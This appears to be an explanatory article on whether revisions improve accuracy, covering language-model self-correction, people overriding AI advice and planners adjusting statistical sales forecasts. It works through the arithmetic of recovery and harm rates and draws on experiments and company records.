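# Do revisions make language model answers more accurate? Self-correction by models and override by people

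## Kinds of revision and the baselines they are judged against

The first answer from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is often changed, either by the model when it reviews its work or by a person who edits or overrules it. Researchers disagree about how often these changes improve the answer, partly because they compare the changed answer with different things.

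*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, on a school arithmetic problem. Christina is buying gift bags for a party at $2 each. She invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per friend, because a quarter of them won't come. How much will she spend? GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent friends and then multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice, and answered $18. When told to look for problems in its answer, it changed the answer to $24, which is right. In an invented continuation, Christina's sister sees the $24, worries about running out of bags, and changes it to $32, the price of a bag for every friend.

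The correct answer to this problem shows that the model's change helped and the sister's did harm. But one problem is weak evidence about whether asking for a second look helps in general. In the paper's companion example, the same model correctly worked out that a month of yogurt costs $75, then on review reported a mistake that was not there. A test of checking has to count both the reviews that help and the reviews that do harm, over many problems. It also has to compare the results with what the same effort would have achieved without a check.

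The initial answer is the model's answer before any model or person revises it. The revised answer is the answer after the revision step, even if the reviser left the initial answer unchanged.

### Why a second attempt can differ from the first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising. Training adjusts the strengths of a vast number of connections inside the model. The trained model produces its reply to a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. An unlucky draw early on can change the rest of the reply.

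A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens. Replies can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the likeliest token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He describes asking one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies varied because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different result, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Once the company's engineers kept the order of addition the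 same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies matched.

This variation can occur even when a model's overall score is steady. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) covers ten runs of the same tests on 26 small and medium models. A model's total score hardly changed between runs, yet small models gave consistent answers only about 50% to 80% of the time. So if a model checks its work and a wrong answer becomes right, simply answering again might have had the same result.

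Many current models also make some revisions before they answer. These reasoning systems first write out intermediate steps. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an example in which the steps for a riddle go through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as possible answers before the model settles on a coffee bean. For such models, the initial answer is the one they give after these steps and any revisions in them.

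Researchers count right and wrong answers using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the replies, here usually an answer key. The problem about Christina's party comes from GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems written by people. Because the questions stay fixed, researchers can score the initial and revised answers to each one and see which changed. The key should be used only for scoring, but some experimenters have also used it to tell the model when to stop revising. This practice, called oracle stopping, inflates the gain because it prevents the model from revising right answers into wrong ones.

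### Four kinds of revision

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without new information from tools, people or answer keys, as GPT-3.5 did with the gift bags. Huang and colleagues used three prompts, which asked the model to answer the question, review its answer and report problems, and then answer again in light of the review. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) follows the same steps on two hard sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, and combines the review and the new answer into one step elsewhere.

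Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can find the right answer didn't give it the first time. One possible reply is that checking is sometimes easier than solving. Stav and colleagues include a puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a long logical formula comes out true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but testing a proposed one only requires working through the formula. The gap is much smaller for Christina's problem, since the obvious way to check the sum is to do it again.

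Revision with external feedback gives the model information it did not have before, such as an error message from running its program, a page from a search engine, or a comment from a person. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark that tests both kinds of self-correction, reports that each produced gains, and that the gains were steadier when the model could consult outside sources.

But a gain here can come mostly from the information rather than the revising. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) judge whether a comparison is fair by whether the model could have used the same help for its first answer. Letting a model search the web only while revising gives the revision an unfair advantage, because the model could have searched before answering. Running a program the model has written doesn't raise this problem,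 because the program has to be written before it can be run.

When a person accepts or overrides a model's advice, the last judgment is human. An override means that the person replaces or changes the model's output with their own judgment. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, break such decisions down for yes-or-no questions, for instance whether a scan shows a disease. They record the person's own first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision, and mark each as right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Four of them matter most, the ones in which person and model disagree:

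| Person's first judgment | Model's advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | corrective overriding |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental overriding |
| wrong | right | right | correct adherence |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental adherence |

The case for letting people override the model rests on the top row. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases. A formula may be good at predicting whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction. Meehl thought such cases were uncommon. Filling in the table also requires knowing what the person judged before seeing the advice. An experimenter can ask for this, but in ordinary work people often see the model's answer first, and then nobody knows what they would have decided without it.

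Editing a draft is the least constrained of the four kinds of revision. The model writes a letter, a summary or a piece of code, and a person changes parts of it. The result may differ from what either would have produced alone, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) allows for this in its account of joint work. Edited drafts are also harder to score, because an editor can fix one false claim in a summary and introduce another, and much writing has no answer key. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, analyzes the two cases involving people separately. In decision tasks people choose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produce open-ended content.

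### Five baselines

A baseline is the result that a revised answer has to beat. The obvious baseline is the initial answer, but it is fair only if the researchers wrote the first prompt as carefully as the request to revise. Huang and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which a model had to write text using every concept on a list. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback did. When Huang and colleagues added this instruction to the first prompt, the model's initial answers beat the revised ones from the earlier experiment.

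Fresh attempts using the same number of model calls are a harder baseline to beat. One round of self-correction in the three-prompt procedure calls the model three times, and two rounds call it five times. Three calls could instead produce three independent answers, from which one takes the most common. Researchers call this self-consistency, and many studies don't compare against it. Stav and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine it, so they report gains over the initial answer, which may or may not hold up against self-consistency.

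Revisions that involve a person have three more baselines: the accuracy of the person alone, the accuracy of the model alone, and the better of those two. A person and a model show complementarity when they are more accurate together than either is alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy, and say it matters because if the pair can't beat its better member, one could just use that member. They call beating the person alone human augmentation.

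An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues recount, shows how far apart these baselines can be. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% when they saw the AI's prediction, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Seeing the prediction therefore raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but left it 4 points below the AI's. With the same design and an AI of the same accuracy, people sorting bird pictures scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is better than either did alone.

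*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tests a chain in which a standard formula recommends an order, a language model revises the recommendation and a person makes the final choice. The full chain scored 0.5338 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.4842 for the better of "human-only" and "AI-only". Even "alone", though, the person and the AI each had the formula's recommendation. The result is good evidence that the person and the language model add to each other, but it doesn't show how either would do without the formula.

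An invented example shows all five baselines. A model answers 1,000 problems like Christina's and gets 70% right. After checking its answers once, it gets 76% right. A person then reviews those answers and changes some, which lowers the score to 74%. The same person working without the model scores 65%, and a majority vote over three fresh attempts by the model scores 78%.

| Baseline | Its accuracy | Revised accuracy | Difference |
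|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | 70% | 74% | +4 points |
| Three fresh attempts, most common answer | 78% | 74% | −4 points |
| Person alone | 65% | 74% | +9 points |
| Model alone, after checking itself | 76% | 74% | −2 points |
| Better of person and model | 76% | 74% | −2 points |

The person's changes lowered accuracy by two points, and a simple vote would have beaten the whole procedure, but a report that gave only the first and third rows would make the procedure look like a success. (Forecasters call scoring each step separately in this way "forecast value added".) The row to judge by depends on which options are available. Where the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, using the model alone is not an option, and beating the unaided doctor is a real gain. A firm that is free to drop the human step should look at the last two rows. None of the rows accounts for the person's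 time.

### Measures of right, wrong and close

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so 740 right out of 1,000 is 74%. A change in accuracy is a net figure, and the same four-point gain can come from a few corrections or from many changes that mostly cancel out. Researchers therefore also report the recovery rate, the share of wrong initial answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate, the share of right initial answers that it makes wrong. The standard error of a 74% score, which is the typical error due to the chance selection of questions, is about 1.4 points on 1,000 questions and 4.4 points on 100. Huang and colleagues left one 100-question set out of their count of changed answers for roughly this reason.

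Much of the older evidence on revision concerns forecasts, which are judged by how close they came because few are exactly right. Company planners have revised computer forecasts for decades. A statistical program projects next month's sales of each product, and a planner who knows about a promotion or a lost customer raises or lowers the figure. Once the month's sales are known, the firm's routine records contain the initial answer, the revised answer and the true figure for many products. They usually lack the forecast the planner would have made without the program, so they are much better suited to comparing revisions with the first baseline, the initial answer, than with the person alone.

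The usual measure for such numbers is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the average, across forecasts, of the size of the miss divided by the actual figure. If the forecasts were 120 and 45 and the sales were 100 and 50, the MAPE is (20/100 + 5/50) / 2 = 15%. MAPE is undefined when actual sales are zero. It also caps the error of a forecast that is too low at 100% but sets no limit on the error of one that is too high.

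Researchers often evaluate probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave a probability of 0.8 to an event that happened and 0.3 to one that did not scores ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.065. A perfect score is 0, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

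A revision to a probability can make it more or less accurate without switching the answer between right and wrong. Suppose a forecaster moves from 0.8 to 0.9. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.01. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.64 to 0.81. The revision therefore lowers the expected squared error only when the true chance of the event is above 85%, and a single outcome isn't enough to tell whether it was.

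## The arithmetic of when a revision raises accuracy

### Right and wrong answers

When an answer can only be right or wrong, revising it has four possible outcomes. A right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong (perhaps as a different wrong answer). Accuracy rises if revisions turn more wrong answers right than right answers wrong, and falls if they do the reverse.

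Call the initial accuracy A, the recovery rate R and the harm rate H. A share 1 − A of the answers start out wrong, and revision fixes a fraction R of them. A share A start out right, and revision spoils a fraction H of them. So:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

This is bookkeeping rather than a theory. It holds exactly for any set of answers that someone scores before and after a revision, whether a model or a person did the revising. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses it to explain why the same recovery and harm rates can help one model and hurt another. Suppose that revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, and apply it to two models that each answer 1,000 questions:

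| | Model that starts at 60% | Model that starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 570 | 855 |
| Right to wrong | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong to right | 120 | 30 |
| Wrong to wrong | 280 | 70 |
| Revised accuracy | 69% | 88.5% |

Revision raises the weaker model's accuracy by 9 points and lowers the stronger model's by 1.5. The revision is equally good in both columns, but the stronger model starts with only 100 wrong answers that revision can correct and 900 right ones that it can make wrong.

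Between the two lies a starting accuracy at which gains and losses cancel. Setting (1 − A) × R equal to A × H and solving for A gives the break-even point:

A* = R / (R + H)

With these rates, the break-even point is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. Revision raises accuracy for a model that starts below that and lowers it for one that starts above. This assumes that spoiling a right answer does as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good. If spoiling does w times as much harm, the break-even point becomes R / (R + wH), which is 75% for w = 2.

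Reitich (2026) expresses the same condition differently in *Correction and Corruption*. The recovery rate must exceed the harm rate multiplied by A / (1 − A). That multiplier is 3 for a model at 75% accuracy and 19 for a model at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19 (about 5.3%) lowers accuracy even if the revision fixes every wrong answer. With a recovery rate of 30%, the harm rate must stay below 20% for a model at 60% accuracy, below 3.3% at 90%, and below 0.3% at 99%.

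*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case of this on the GSM8K word problems. Asking the question again raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B, a small model, from 71.0% to 78.1%, but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy despite its lower harm rate (3.2% against 8.3%) because it started above its break-even point of about 88%. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 71%, it would have gained nearly 5 points.

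The recovery rate probably also falls as models improve, because the questions a strong model still gets wrong tend to be hard. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) calls this the error depth hypothesis and reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. This is weak evidence, since there are only three models and they differ in much besides strength, but the hypothesis is plausible without it.

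In 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues, a prompt telling Llama3-8B to change its answer only when it was sure cut the model's average harm rate from 9.1% to 3.8%, but also halved its average recovery rate, from 29.3% to 14.6%. The break-even point implied by those averages rose only from about 76% to 79%.

Accuracy before and after a revision doesn't determine the rate at which wrong answers are fixed or the rate at which right answers are spoiled. Reitich uses a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after checking its answers. It therefore spoiled 8 more answers than it fixed. Only 9 answers were wrong to begin with, so GPT-4 may have fixed none and spoiled 8, fixed all 9 and spoiled 17, or done something in between. Finding the actual rates requires comparing the answers question by question.

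The rates also depend on whose solution a model is shown and on the mix of questions. Reitich gave one model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it was shown Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it was shown Llama's. Rates pooled over five levels of difficulty predicted Mistral's new accuracy to within about 1 percentage point when the mix stayed the same, but were off by 7 points on average when applied to one level at a time. A break-even point measured on one set of questions is therefore only a rough guide to another set.

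### Repeated revisions

If R and H stay the same in every round, repeated revision moves a model's accuracy toward the break-even point, whatever accuracy it starts with. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − R − H. For the rates above, that factor is 0.65 and the break-even point is 86%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 69%, then 74.9%, then 78.7%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5%, then 87.5%, then 86.9%.

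Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive this result and test it on eight models. They estimated the rates from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the models' accuracy over five rounds. They also derive that when an answer key protects the right answers, the harm rate is zero and accuracy climbs towards 100% with any recovery rate above zero. Even blind guessing would get there on a multiple-choice test, so oracle stopping can make a poor reviser look good.

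The assumption of constant rates is less safe than the good fit suggests. If the first round fixes the easy errors, the remaining errors are harder to fix and R falls in the second round. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which tried up to five passes, reports that passes after the first revision added almost nothing.

### Numerical forecasts

For a numerical forecast, such as next month's sales, let e be the initial error, meaning the outcome minus the forecast, and let a be the adjustment that someone adds to the forecast. The error after the adjustment is e − a. The squared error therefore falls by

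e² − (e − a)² = a(2e − a)

Adjusting a single forecast reduces its squared error only if the adjustment has the same sign as the error and is less than twice its size. The same condition determines whether the absolute error and absolute percentage error fall.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the example of a statistical forecast of 600 units that a planner raises to 650, after which the firm sells 580. Here e is −20 and a is +50. The miss grows from 20 units to 70, and the squared error from 400 to 4,900. Fildes and Goodwin call this a wrong-sided adjustment, and it always increases the error. A change in the right direction can also increase the error if it is too large. If the planner had cut the forecast to 550, the miss would have been 30 units, 10 more than with no change. Any figure between 560 and 600 would have reduced the error.

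The same condition gives the 85% threshold mentioned earlier for the Brier score. Raising a probability from 0.8 to 0.9 improves the expected score only if the true probability is above 0.85, because the original estimate has to be too low on average by more than half the adjustment.

Over many forecasts, the average squared error falls by 2E[ae] − E[a²], where E[ ] stands for the average. The E[ae] term measures how well the adjustments track the errors they are meant to correct. If they don't track them at all, E[ae] is zero and the average squared error rises by E[a²], the mean square of the adjustments. For example, if statistical forecasts have a mean squared error of 10,000 (a typical miss of 100 units) and a planner adds or subtracts 50 units on the toss of a coin, the mean squared error rises to 12,500 (a typical miss of about 112). Small adjustments of this kind do little damage,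 because the harm grows with the square of their size. Coin-toss adjustments of 10 units would raise the mean squared error only to 10,100.

Most planners presumably do better than a coin but worse than perfect, and then it can pay to keep only part of each adjustment. If a firm keeps a fraction k, the average squared error falls by 2kE[ae] − k²E[a²]. This is largest when

k = E[ae] / E[a²]

which is also the slope of the line through the origin that best predicts the errors from the adjustments. An invented record of four months shows how it works:

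| Month | Error of the statistical forecast (e) | Planner's adjustment (a) | Error after the full adjustment | Error after 34% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +80 | +100 | −20 | +46 |
| 2 | −60 | −50 | −10 | −43 |
| 3 | −20 | +100 | −120 | −54 |
| 4 | +10 | −50 | +60 | +27 |
| Mean squared error | 2,625 | | 4,625 | 1,903 |

The average of a × e is 2,125 and the average of a² is 6,250, so the best fraction of each adjustment to apply is 2,125 / 6,250 = 0.34. Applying the adjustments in full makes the forecasts much worse than the statistical forecasts alone, while applying a third of each makes them better. The planner had useful information but overreacted to it. In general, full adjustments improve accuracy only if the best fraction is above one half.

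A firm has to estimate this fraction from past adjustments and apply it to new ones, and four months of data would be far too little. Using the same fraction for every adjustment may also be a mistake. The firm may do best to apply a planner's adjustment in full when the planner has heard about a big promotion, and to ignore the same planner's routine tweaks.

### Overriding yes-or-no answers

With a yes-or-no question, a person who agrees with the model leaves its answer standing, so only disagreements can affect the score. And because there are just two possible answers, one of the two must be right whenever they disagree. Every override therefore either fixes an error or creates one. If a person overrides n answers out of N and is right in a fraction q of those cases, accuracy changes by

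n(2q − 1) / N

When a question has only two possible answers, revisions raise accuracy only if q, the share of revisions that are right, is more than one half. Suppose that a model reads 1,000 scans for signs of a disease and a doctor reverses its answer on 100. If the doctor is right on 55 of them, the model was right on the other 45, so accuracy rises by 1 point. If the doctor is right on only 45, accuracy falls by 1 point.

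The doctor's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, but a doctor who overrides the model at every disagreement will score exactly that, because every final answer is then the doctor's. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the 1,000 scans, the doctor is right on 70%, and they disagree on 300. The model must be right on 200 of those 300 and the doctor on 100, so overriding every time lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%. A doctor who is less accurate than the model can still improve on it by choosing well when to override. For example, overriding just 60 of the 300, and being right on 45 of those, raises accuracy from 80% to 83%.

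The one-half rule doesn't hold when there are more than two options, because a person can replace one wrong answer with another. Overrides then raise accuracy if the person is right more often than the model was in the overridden cases, even if the person is right less than half the time. The rule also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should change the model's "no" to "yes" whenever the chance of disease is above 1 in 11, even if most of those overrides are wrong.

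### What a second look can add

This arithmetic doesn't explain where a good revision comes from. A person can supply a fact that the model didn't have, but when a model checks its own work without outside help, the only new information it has is its own answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) write in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-improvement cannot create information that is not already in the model.

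But one answer doesn't use everything in the model. It is a single random sample, which may miss the answer the model would usually give. The model may also fail to use an ability it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models left errors in their own output uncorrected but fixed the same errors when they came from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank this gap by 89% on average. The word contains no information about the question, so the models must already have been able to make those corrections.

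Checking an answer can also be easier than finding one. In Stav and colleagues' puzzle, for example, testing a proposed solution to the logical formula takes no search. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can be good at checking answers without being good at producing them. The proof concerns a model that scores an answer by how much more probable training has made that answer. Such a model can score every right answer above every wrong one even if training has raised its chance of producing a right answer by no more than a constant factor. If that chance was tiny before training, it stays tiny, so the model could recognize a right answer and still almost never produce one.

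Many questions aren't much easier to check than to solve. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that models can correct themselves without help on tasks with unusually favorable properties, such as answers that break down into separate parts, but find no convincing success with prompting alone on tasks in general. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports results for Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. When the models checked their own answers one way, the model with 7 billion parameters had a relative gain of 7.5%, while the one with 14 billion had a relative loss of 6.1%. With another way of checking, the larger model gained 1.8%. So a model's own checks can make its answers worse, and a larger model doesn't reliably check better.

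After noticing an error, a model must also find the right answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* separates these two steps by telling models whether their answers to four-choice questions were right. Learning that an answer is wrong rules out one option, so a blind guess among the remaining three is right 33.3% of the time. With this help, GPT-4o scored 7.4 points higher than when it reflected alone, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 1.1 points higher.

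Asking a model to check itself several times doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that misread the question may well misread it the same way on every check. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) models this as a shared blind spot and derives that repeated self-critique can raise confidence without adding independent evidence that the answer is right.

### Counting the same evidence twice

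People can also have this problem when they know much the same things as the model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it from separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

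If the doctor and the AI are instead both reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, so that the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor flags, the AI's flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the flag as independent confirmation will put the chance at 83%. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as if it were separate.

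Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI advice into two parts. One is the most that the AI's information could add to what the person already knows. The other is the loss from using that information badly, and if it is the larger of the two, the person would do better without the advice. To see when that happens, they imagine a pool of clues about some unknown number. The person has seen some of the clues and the AI has seen others, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person has already seen. The strength of a source is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let b be the strength of what everyone knows beforehand, h the person's strength and m the AI's. A person working alone has an expected squared error of 1 / (b + h). One who takes the AI's advice and ignores the overlap has

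1/T + 2λm/T², where T = b + h + m

The last term is the penalty for overlap. With b and h both set to 1, and with the person already knowing 60% of the AI's clues, the expected squared errors are:

| AI's strength (m) | Person alone | AI alone | Together, overlap ignored | Together, overlap allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
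| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes this person slightly less accurate. The AI of equal strength makes the pair more accurate than either alone, and the strong AI is more accurate without the person. Someone who allowed for the overlap would gain from the advice in every row. In this model, even weak advice helps unless the person already knows more than half of what the AI knows, in which case it can do harm.

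Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the theory to yes-or-no decisions and add a measure of trust, the weight that people give to the AI's evidence. In their model, distrust partly protects people who double-count the evidence they share with the AI. Someone who gives the AI's evidence half weight isn't harmed until the overlap reaches 75%. They then fit the theory to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered test questions before and after seeing an AI's response. The estimated overlaps were only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and the data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap. People mostly gave the AI too little weight, about a quarter of what it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they went along with it 70% of the time, while a rule that followed it about 92% of the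 time would have scored 2.6 points higher.

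## Company records of people adjusting statistical forecasts

Demand planners, the people who revise a firm's computer sales forecasts, often do so in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production. The software often makes these forecasts by exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past sales in which recent months count most.

Once actual sales are known, many firms score each step of the forecasting process by its forecast value added, the change in forecast error that the step produced. Doherty (2024) describes the usual procedure in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*. The firm starts with a naive forecast as a baseline, typically that next month's sales will equal this month's. It then calculates the average error of the naive forecast, of the software's forecast, and of the forecast after each person's changes. If those errors were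 40%, 35% and 38%, the software would have reduced the error by 5 percentage points and the planners would have increased it by 3.

### Four British-based companies

Fildes, Goodwin and their colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a national retailer, a food company, a subsidiary of an American drug company, and a maker of own-label cleaning products. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on their meetings. The drug company held 17 such meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of staff time.

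They report that planners adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average. This figure can only describe the three manufacturers, because the retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week and changed about 8% of them. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same companies, gives a share of only 19% across all four companies, because 84% of the forecasts came from the retailer. The evidence on adjustments therefore comes from about 12,900 changed forecasts, which is still a large number.

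Outside the retailer, the adjustments cut the mean absolute percentage error by 3.6 points. That is a modest return on so many meetings, but the average hides two large and opposite effects. The working paper gives these errors for the manufacturers:

| | Naive forecast | Software | After the planners' change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts raised (4,013), mean error | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Forecasts lowered (3,392), mean error | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
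| Forecasts raised, median error | 25.8% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Forecasts lowered, median error | 25.2% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Upward changes raised the mean error by 10.5 points, which erased the software's advantage over the naive forecast. Downward changes lowered it by 20.3 points. Averaged over all the changes, the net gain was 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on upward changes would have raised the gain to over 20 points, but that seems to be the average for the downward changes alone. Averaged over every forecast the planners changed, the gain would have been about 9 points.

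Upward changes slightly reduced the median error, so much of the added error came from a minority of very bad misses. Percentage errors also exaggerate those misses, because the percentage error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. Counting the changes made in the wrong direction avoids this problem, and the gap between upward and downward changes is then much smaller. By that count, 34% of upward changes were wrong, compared with 28% of downward ones.

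Planners also went too far when they raised a forecast. The forecasts they raised had typically been about 10% too low, so they had mostly picked the right ones, but afterwards the typical forecast was 9% too high. The forecasts they lowered typically went from 14% too high to 2% too low. Fildes and Goodwin attributed the difference to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. Of the upward changes that followed a change in the wrong direction, 43% were also in the wrong direction. This counts against another explanation they considered, that promotions worked but a month later than expected, because planners would then seldom have been wrong twice in a row.

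Larger changes were more often in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, the larger half went the right way 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to planners wanting a good reason before they make a big change, which could embarrass them in front of senior managers. Small changes may have little to do with information. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the early forecasts than the later ones because they get tired.

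It is less clear that small changes do much harm. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the later journal version, reports that small changes often damaged accuracy. But when the researchers used later data from the same firms to test a ban on the smaller half of changes, the mean error did not fall. The stronger argument against small changes is that they waste time.

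### What the retailer was forecasting

Upward changes by the retailer's planners roughly doubled the mean error, from 32% to 65%, and 83% of those changes were too large or in the wrong direction. The typical forecast they raised had been almost exactly right before the change.

The interviews showed that this happened because the planners were often estimating how much stock to hold and calling the result a forecast. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 so that the shops would run out only if demand was unusually high. A good sales forecast should be too low about half the time, but a good stock level should rarely be too low, so sensible planners look biased when their stock levels are scored as forecasts.

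This doesn't show that they were good at setting stock levels. They had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether they were overstocking. Colleagues could also have mistaken their figures for forecasts of expected sales. This confusion isn't limited to one firm. In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues describe work by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov in which forecasters overestimated sales because they failed to separate a sales forecast from a demand plan. Anyone who scores a person's edits to a model's answers could make the same mistake if the editor had a different goal from the one the answer key measures.

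When the retailer's planners lowered forecasts, they improved on poor software but still did worse than a naive forecast, which assumes nothing will change. Their changes cut the mean error from 40.9% to 28.5%, while the naive forecast for the same products had an error of 24.5%.

### Averaging the model and the manager

A firm that distrusts both its software and its managers can average their forecasts. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, who had examined five companies, proposed this in 1990 as a rule of "50% model + 50% manager", with the manager forecasting independently of the model. If the two make different mistakes, some of their errors cancel. For example, if a model predicts sales of 600 units, a manager predicts 700, and actual sales are 640, the forecasts miss by 40 and 60, but their average misses by only 10.

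The planners in the four companies had seen the software's forecast before making theirs, so the two were not independent. Averaging them simply halves each change. Fildes and colleagues tested this on data they had held back, along with a rule that gave the software's forecast and the planners' change whatever weights had worked best in earlier data. The mean errors were:

| | Software alone | Full change | Half the change | Fitted weights |
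|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Halving the upward changes reduced the mean error, but leaving the software's forecast alone would have reduced it further. For the manufacturers, however, halving the upward changes gave a lower median error (18.1%) than either the software's forecast (21.0%) or the full change (21.7%), which is what averaging the two forecasts is supposed to achieve.

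Halving the downward changes gave a worse mean error, but the 49.3% in the table is suspect. Halving a change gives the average of the statistical and adjusted forecasts. On the same set of forecasts, the mean error of that average can't exceed the average of the two mean errors, which here is 41.2%. The researchers trimmed extreme cases before calculating the means, and may have trimmed different cases for different methods. The manufacturers' median error fell slightly when their downward changes were halved, so the retailer's data are better evidence that halving these changes does harm.

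The fitted weights are examples from company data of the "best fraction" of an adjustment described earlier. For the manufacturers as a group, the best weight was 0.45 on upward changes, so halving them was about right. It was 0.99 on downward changes, so those were almost exactly the right size on average. The retailer's weights were 0.27 for upward changes and 0.62 for downward ones. Applying a single rule to all changes would have lost much of what the planners knew about falling sales.

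Newer methods are designed to learn how to combine statistical forecasts with human judgment. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) reports that Brau and colleagues tested one called integrative judgment learning, which beat ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and in most of their field comparisons.

### A reanalysis of six studies

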